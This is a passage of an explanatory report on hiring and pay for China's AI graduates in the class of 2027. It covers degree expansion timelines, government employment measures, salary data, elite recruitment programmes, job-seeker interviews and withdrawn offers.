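A Chinese bachelor's degree normally takes four years and a master's two or three, so most of the new places won't produce graduates until around 2030.

| Students | Start | Usual graduation |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in the class of 2027 | Autumn 2023 | 2027 |
| First students on embodied intelligence degrees approved in 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 2030 |
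| Master's students who take the December 2026 examination | Autumn 2027 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Undergraduates who enter in the last year of the expansion | Autumn 2030 | 2034 |

Undergraduates in the class of 2027 chose their degrees in summer 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 expansion comes too late to give employers more candidates from this class. It may slightly reduce the number of candidates in the short term if it encourages more of these students to stay at university for a master's.

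Demand for AI skills can change a great deal during a four-year degree. In Liepin and Tsinghua's data, basic algorithms and models fell from about half of that demand in 2022, when students on four-year degrees graduating in 2026 enrolled, to 20% in 2026. The number of algorithm jobs would also have fallen unless total demand for AI skills grew to at least about two and a half times its 2022 level.

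Some shortages are too brief for universities to address. The Shanghai government, for example, called the rush for agent developers after OpenClaw's release in February 2026 a short-term shortage. A degree designed that spring would produce its first graduates in 2030, when companies may be using different tools.

Embodied intelligence carries a similar risk. Carmakers and robot companies want engineers now, but demand in 2030 will depend on how many robots they can sell. If sales disappoint, graduates with broad training in control, mechanics and programming will have more jobs to choose from than those who learned only one company's robot system.

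Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, made a related argument when the ministry announced its AI plan. He wants universities to stop training people for a fixed role because AI models change every few months. He wants graduates who can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar field and keep trying after they fail, and compares them to stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of cell.

His approach suits a four-year degree, but employers who want project experience may reject adaptable graduates. Universities could reduce that problem by changing individual courses and arranging internships, without waiting for approval of a new degree. ShanghaiTech University also recommends changing the skills students learn rather than the names of degrees, because it found that university courses lag behind the job market.

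### Government measures

The government is trying to train more people in AI while protecting workers from it. The General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, included both aims in a document on AI and employment dated 16 October 2026 and released a week later. The document contains 18 tasks, and 第一财经's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces the full text.

The document encourages universities to expand urgently needed AI subjects faster than usual and to offer more "micro-majors", short sets of courses that students take alongside their main degree. It also calls on them to send students into companies and bring working engineers into the classroom. These measures could reach current students, and time in companies would address the lack of practical experience that Guo describes. But the document sets no budget, deadline or targets for student numbers.

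The State Council encourages companies to try a "buffer period" before introducing AI on a large scale, during which they would warn staff at risk of losing their jobs and help them move to other work. This would do little for graduates a company never hires.

In July, the labour ministry and three other government bodies promised to speed up work on a system for assessing AI's effect on jobs, according to 界面新闻's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026). The ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes programmes to create AI jobs and help people change occupation, and it lists university graduates among the groups who should receive more skills training. 科技日报's *拓宽新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) describes these programmes but gives no figures for jobs or training places.

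The ministry helps graduates most immediately by matching them with employers, through its June campaign for internet companies and its autumn job fairs. These events help students find openings but don't teach them the skills they lack, and many of the companies would have advertised the same jobs anyway.

The State Council has also ordered a survey of how widely employers use AI, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how skill requirements are changing. If the survey separates new graduates from experienced workers and counts filled jobs as well as vacancies, it could measure the shortage much better than the platforms' ratios.

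## Who had received offers by December 2026, and at what pay?

By early December 2026, Chinese technology companies were promising a few top AI students at least a million yuan (about $149,000) a year, while some applicants with research papers and several internships had no offers. No company or ministry appears to have published a count of offers to the class of 2027, so the number of students in either group is unknown.

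### Why the pay figures differ

Published figures for pay in AI jobs range from about 9,000 yuan a month to the equivalent of more than 80,000, mainly because they cover different jobs and levels of experience.

| Who the figure covers (2026) | Pay | Twelve months' pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI data trainers, graduate hiring (51job, August) | 8,977 yuan a month (median) | 108,000 yuan |
| AI engineers, July–September (China Central Television) | 18,000 yuan a month (starting pay) | 216,000 yuan |
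| Large-model algorithm engineers, graduate hiring (51job, August) | 27,329 yuan a month (median) | 328,000 yuan |
| Algorithm engineers at all levels of experience (51job, November) | 34,250 yuan a month (average) | 411,000 yuan |
| New AI jobs at all levels in the "new economy" (Maimai, January–July) | 63,160 yuan a month (average) | 758,000 yuan |
| Recruits to some elite programmes | Not quoted monthly | 1 million yuan or more |

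The 18,000 yuan figure comes from China Central Television's finance channel, which 第一财经 quoted on 2 December. The Chinese term, *qixin*, means starting pay, but here it could refer to what newcomers earn or to the bottom of the advertised pay range. 第一财经 doesn't specify which, or whether the figure covers only new graduates.

The median of 27,329 yuan in 51job's graduate hiring survey is for the best-paid specialism. Du also reported medians above 26,000 yuan for deep learning and multimodal AI, but the figure for AI data trainers was less than a third of the top median. Du describes these figures as expected pay. 51job published them in August, when most large companies had only just opened applications, so they can't record the contracts that students signed that autumn.

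The average of 34,250 yuan that 第一财经日报 reported in November includes engineers with years of experience. A few very high salaries also raise an average more than a median. Maimai's average is even higher, probably because the site attracts more senior technology staff and its figure covers only technology-driven industries.

Pay also depends on the kind of AI job a graduate gets. Fufu, a master's student in AI at a university in north-east China, is one of three job-seekers whom 子墨, 小天 and Vinco (2026) interviewed for *AI毕业生的Offer*. She estimates that algorithm jobs pay at least 1.5 times as much as jobs developing agents. Dividing 51job's 27,329 yuan by 1.5 gives about 18,200 yuan, close to the television channel's figure for AI engineers. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if most of those engineers build applications.

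Jobs labelled as AI roles don't always pay well. 凯斯 found an advertisement offering 9,000 to 12,000 yuan a month for AI-assisted content work on the social platform Xiaohongshu. The employer wanted one person to match the output and quality of a small team.

The million-yuan figures are for yearly packages, which can include bonuses and shares. The table's other yearly amounts are only monthly pay multiplied by twelve, so the pay gap between an elite recruit and an ordinary algorithm engineer is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

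### Elite programmes

Baidu, Tencent and Meituan recruit some of their best-paid graduates through separate programmes. ByteDance's Seed team does its own hiring for work on the company's main models.

| Channel | Who it is for | Number of recruits | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's AIDU | Doctoral and outstanding master's students in the class of 2027 | Not established | Pay from 1 million yuan a year |
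| Tencent's Qingyun | Top students in six technical fields | Not established | No upper limit on pay; some interns may earn the same as permanent staff |
| Meituan's Beidou | Top technology students worldwide | Not established | Research on large models, self-driving vehicles and drones |
| ByteDance's Seed | 2027 graduates with notable work on large models | About 100 | Work on ByteDance's main models; pay not established |

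Baidu's most specificprom­ise about pay among these programmes is for AIDU, where graduates start at a million yuan a year, according to 凯斯's account of the company's recruitment material. The programme also offers access to equipment that few universities can afford. Taibo (2025), a business news site, reported that recruits in the class of 2026 would have computing power on the scale of tens of thousands of AI processors and would work on products with very many users. They presumably share the processors with other staff. That year's programme covered 11 research fields and 23 of Baidu's core businesses, and Jiang and Feng described it as the company's largest AI recruitment drive.

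Tencent's promise of "no upper limit" is less useful to an applicant because it sets no minimum. A company could keep that promise by paying one exceptional researcher several million yuan and everyone else in the programme an ordinary salary. 陈 found that recruitment channels for top students used the same slogan that August.

In August 2025, Tencent also planned a trainee scheme for AI product managers, separate from its technical research route, according to 李 (2025), a reporter for 环球网. The scheme was for the class of 2026 and would include mentors and specialised training.

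Meituan accepts applications to Beidou all year. One of its class of 2026 recruits, a Tsinghua University master's graduate using the pseudonym Yu Bai, described his job search to 中新经纬. He began applying in early August 2025 and received algorithm offers from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Several companies offered him packages of just over a million yuan a year. He didn't say whether Meituan was one of them.

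Yu Bai had worked on large models as an intern at three companies, including Tencent and the chipmaker AMD. He thinks interviewers cared most about whether he could turn a business problem into one that AI could solve. An interviewer at Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, asked him how to recommend travel routes automatically. He proposed using a search system to turn subjective descriptions of places into measurable scores that a route-planning program could use. The interviewer seemed to like the idea.

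These programmes are too small to affect most applicants. Alibaba's equivalent, Ali Star, has taken only about 13 people a year since 2011. Even if Baidu, Meituan and Alibaba each took 100 people through their programmes, as many as Seed planned to hire, the four companies would take 400 in total. That is under 2% of the roughly 21,000 graduates a year in their most recent published hiring plans.

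### From 620,000 to 1.03 million yuan

Offers to one doctoral graduate of the University of Science and Technology of China rose by two-thirds within a few weeks. In June 2026 the graduate was ready to accept 620,000 yuan a year. A second company then offered about 850,000, and shortly before the graduate was due to start work, they accepted a third company's offer of 1.03 million.

凯斯 takes the story from an interview that Yang Hongbo, co-founder of the headhunting firm INR, gave to another Chinese publication in September. Yang doesn't name the companies, and headhunters benefit when employers believe they must offer high pay and hire quickly. The dates also suggest that the graduate belonged to the class of 2026, so the story isn't evidence of what the class of 2027 received.

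The three offers came from three different companies, so the extra 410,000 yuan doesn't mean that market pay rose by that much in a few weeks. The last company may have needed the graduate's specialism more. The case still shows how much a strong candidate can gain from having several offers at once.

凯斯 also mentions a computer science PhD with an offer of 7 million yuan a year and a young researcher whose manager promised them 3 million once they became a permanent employee. The article names neither person nor their employers.

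Fufu had heard of interns earning 8,000 or 9,000 yuan a day, at least 16 times the top rate ByteDance announced for its research, development and product interns in March. She guesses that about one in fifty computing, AI or software students at a university like hers reaches that level, and says most of them go on to a doctorate instead of taking a job.

### Applicants without offers

In August, 虎嗅网 published interviews with four job-seekers from the class of 2027, none of whom reported a formal offer. This is weak evidence of a bad season, because large companies had opened their main rounds only about two weeks earlier. The interviews by 子墨 and colleagues, published on 5 November, are more informative because by then companies had had three months to decide.

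| Job-seeker | Degree | Position when interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Frida (August) | Bachelor's in Chinese literature | 40 to 50 applications, one interview at a large internet company |
| Xiaobin (August) | Master's in software engineering | Three or four interviews, waiting for results |
| Dangdang (August) | Bachelor's in computer science | Two invitations to interview |
| Daze (August) | Master's in software engineering | Over 20 applications, four or five interviews, no formal offer |
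| Xiaolu (August) | Master's in psychology, class of 2026 | In a permanent job after an internship |
| Li (November) | Master's in data science | Hundreds of applications, over ten companies' interviews, no offer |
| Fufu (November) | Master's in AI | Applying mainly to state employers |
| Rain (November) | Master's in computer science | Two offers, both dependent on a three-month internship |

Li had the strongest record of those without an offer. After studying biomedicine at one of China's C9 universities, Li moved to a leading university in Singapore for a master's, published three papers and did three internships, the last at a large internet company. Li began applying in June, mostly for technical AI jobs at large companies and at smaller firms those companies had invested in. Several companies held three or four rounds of interviews and then said they had no places left. Some asked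 whether Li would consider a different job or work through an outsourcing firm.

Li compares this to "fish farming", in which a company keeps a stock of candidates it may never hire. Employers may do this because they expect some of their first choices to decline. Yu Bai, for example, had at least four offers and could accept only one, so each of the other companies needed a replacement. If the first choices accept, the candidates kept waiting learn only at the end that no place is left.

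By November Li had lowered the minimum acceptable salary from 300,000 yuan a year to something above 200,000. A salary of 300,000 is 25,000 a month, about the median that 凯斯 gives for new graduates in core AI research and development. A salary of 200,000 is about 17,000 a month, slightly below the television channel's starting pay for AI engineers. Li was also talking to teams that wanted to use AI in games. Those jobs paid less than technical jobs at large internet companies but seemed more interesting.

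Rain, who studied at City University of Hong Kong, had two offers, but both employers wanted a three-month internship before deciding whether to hire. Rain had already started one internship and was due to begin the other in December, before the first ended. A count of offers would include both, although Rain might get neither job.

Before Xiaolu got her job, ByteDance turned down her applications five times at the CV stage, and Meituan and Alibaba also rejected her several times. Some of her classmates, including people with two degrees from leading universities, didn't find a job until the spring round.

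The journalists interviewed only eight people, and neither article explains how those people were selected. An article about disappointed AI graduates is more likely to include someone like Li than someone who accepted the first good offer in September. The interviews can show what went wrong for particular applicants, but not what share of the class of 2027 had the same experience.

Fufu, by contrast, says that classmates who had interned at large technology companies could nearly always get an offer from one, but that many chose not to sign because they saw no future in the work. She didn't say how many classmates she meant. If she is right, offers were fairly easy to get for these students and very hard for Li, whose record looks at least as good.

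### Reasons for the rejections

Li thinks companies had already built the teams they needed. In 2025 AI agents were new, and companies hired people with relevant experience before they knew exactly what the work would be. By autumn 2026 many agents were finished products with similar competitors, and interviewers wanted to know which specific problem an applicant could solve.

This explanation may fit large companies better than the whole market. Of the companies in 51job's August survey that were recruiting AI staff on campus, 56.8% had increased their hiring. But 62.4% of these companies were taking no more than five AI graduates, and only 5.9% were taking more than 30, the education-business site 多鲸 (2026) reported in *一边缩招，一边抢人*.

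About 1,900 companies in the survey were recruiting AI staff on campus. If 62.4% of them hired five graduates each, that would be about 5,900 hires, fewer than Alibaba's 7,000 openings for the class of 2026. A student who applied only to famous companies would miss these jobs, but finding them would mean searching more than a thousand employers.

Li also believes that large companies keep most of their places for their own interns. ByteDance's March forecast implied that it would convert 3,500 interns. If it did so and made 5,000 graduate offers in total, about as many as it planned for the class of 2026, 1,500 would be left for other applicants. The actual number depends on whether ByteDance counts conversions in its graduate total and how far it expanded that total in 2026.

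For applicants from outside, an internship in the wrong specialism may not help much. Xiaobin and Daze both found that employers wanted experience in the exact field they were hiring for. Li and Fufu had a related problem. Their "AI" internships were mostly ordinary back-end programming (work on the parts of a system that users don't see), which doesn't provide the experience that an algorithm team wants. Li's team used agents to process data and write code faster, but the work had barely changed.

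Practice projects can be just as unhelpful. Fufu spent over half a year preparing for her first internship and used two online-course projects that nearly every applicant for back-end jobs has done. Her first applications, in December 2025, all failed. She received her first internship offer in March 2026.

AI skills also become outdated quickly. Xiaobin doubts that every AI job a graduate takes in 2026 will still exist a year later. Fufu expects demand for agent developers to last only a few years, and thinks people without important papers or algorithm internships are easy to replace. The risk of having outdated skills is greatest for students who change direction to follow demand, as Li did, because retraining can take longer than the boom. This risk doesn't explain why one applicant gets a job and another doesn't, since competitors' skills become outdated at the same speed.

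子墨 and colleagues suggest that cooling investment contributed. Valuations of AI companies fell sharply in July and again in October, and the share prices of two leading Chinese model developers dropped more than 80% from their peaks. Start-ups that depend on investors may well have cut hiring as a result. Cooling investment is a weaker explanation for rejections at Alibaba, whose capital spending that autumn was still far above the previous year's level.

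Finally, too many people may be applying for the same AI jobs. 李 reported that when Tencent opened recruitment for the class of 2026, it told students that jobs developing apps, games and web pages had many vacancies but relatively few applicants. A student willing to do that work had a better chance of an offer. It isn't clear whether the same was true for the class of 2027.

### State employers as an alternative

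Some AI students prefer a secure state job to a higher salary. Fufu ranks the electricity grid, the state tobacco company and the big energy companies first, then banks, then large technology companies. During one internship, at an online retailer, she worked past midnight every day for a week in the June sales. She also doubts the higher pay would last, because she expects a career at a large technology company to end after eight to ten years.

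She estimates that ten years at an average of 500,000 yuan a year would bring in 5 million, of which she might save 2 or 3 million, since people who earn more also spend more. That average is well above twelve months' pay for a new algorithm engineer in 51job's survey, so her estimate depends on substantial raises or bonuses.

State employers were also offering fewer places. China's four largest state banks planned to hire about 64,000 people in their campus recruitment for 2027, down from 71,500 the year before and 77,600 the year before that, according to 多鲸. The central civil service examination offered 2,428 fewer posts than a year earlier, although the number meant mainly for fresh graduates stayed about the same. Fufu had heard that one bank cut its intake from 500 to 100, but a cut that large was probably unusual, since the four banks' planned hiring fell by only about 10% in total.

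### End-of-season figures

The hiring season was nearly over by 2 December, but the labour ministry was still reporting vacancies, not offers. The closest available figures for the large technology companies are mostly hiring plans.

| What is missing for the class of 2027 | Closest available figure |
|---|---|
| Offers each company made | ByteDance's plan for more than 5,000 in the class of 2026 |
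| Offers students accepted | None |
| Interns who received permanent jobs | ByteDance's March forecast of more than half |
| Share of recruits in AI jobs | Shares of openings, such as Alibaba's 80% |
| Pay in signed contracts | Surveys and advertisements |
| Offers companies withdrew | Individual cases from the class of 2026 |

Tencent came closest to publishing hiring results during a recruitment season. In August 2025, its recruitment team promised monthly updates on how far it had filled each type of job, to help applicants choose less crowded ones. It isn't clear whether Tencent continued the updates for the class of 2027.

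Even a full count of offers would not show how many students had jobs, because strong applicants receive several. If one student has four offers, a second has one and a third has none, the count is five, but at most two of the three will have a job. Companies would also need to publish how many offers were accepted.

Some students with offers were still undecided in December. 宁波晚报 (Ningbo Evening News, 2026) interviewed a finance master's graduate for *秋招没找到心仪工作 是“先将就”还是“再等等”？*. She had several offers in her own field but found the jobs dull, and was considering a job as a trainee manager at a hotpot restaurant because it had clear pay and fixed hours. She planned to sign if nothing better came up by early December. Her case does not involve AI, but it shows a problem with counting offers, which would make her look several times as successful as someone who had accepted their only offer.

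More offers will follow from companies still accepting applications in December and from the spring round. In September, 51job told the class of 2027 that extra hiring rounds to fill vacancies had become routine, according to 界面新闻's *前程无忧发布2027届毕业生秋招提示* (2026).

### Withdrawn offers

An offer can still fall through months after a student accepts it, as happened to some students in the class of 2026. Journalists found these cases by looking for such stories, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

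新周刊's *入职前5天被毁约的校招生，陷入至暗时刻* (2026) describes a graduate, Zhou Shulin, who had several offers in autumn 2025 and chose a technology company because it paid the most. The company withdrew the job by telephone five days before he was due to start, after he had rented a flat. It had announced about 500 graduate offers for that class, but its social media posts showed fewer than 50 people at the training for new staff. This doesn't prove that it withdrew the rest, since some students may have declined, the company may have made fewer offers than it announced, or there may have been other training groups.

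A company that cancels a job offer may owe the graduate very little. The student, employer and university usually sign a three-party agreement that sets how much the student or employer must pay for breaking it. 最人物's *“女首富逼走应届生”，不是第一次* (2026) describes a computer science graduate who received 1,000 yuan when a private company cancelled his job shortly before his start date. He would have owed the company the same amount if he had left for a better offer. Another graduate's agreement set the penalty at 5,000 yuan, but the company never returned the signed copy.

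A low penalty helps students with several offers because they can change their minds cheaply, but it is much worse for someone who stopped looking after signing and has missed the hiring season.

Graduates can still lose their jobs after starting work. Xingyu, a maker of car lamps, hired 440 graduates in July 2026 and in August began pressing them to leave. They could resign with half a month's pay or move to the production line for 20 yuan an hour. Of the 440 graduates, 107 ended their contracts. Xingyu apologised on 27 August after a public outcry, and many of those who had left received 15,000 yuan each.

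Most of the class of 2027 will start work in summer 2027, so companies still have more than six months to withdraw the offers they made in autumn 2026.
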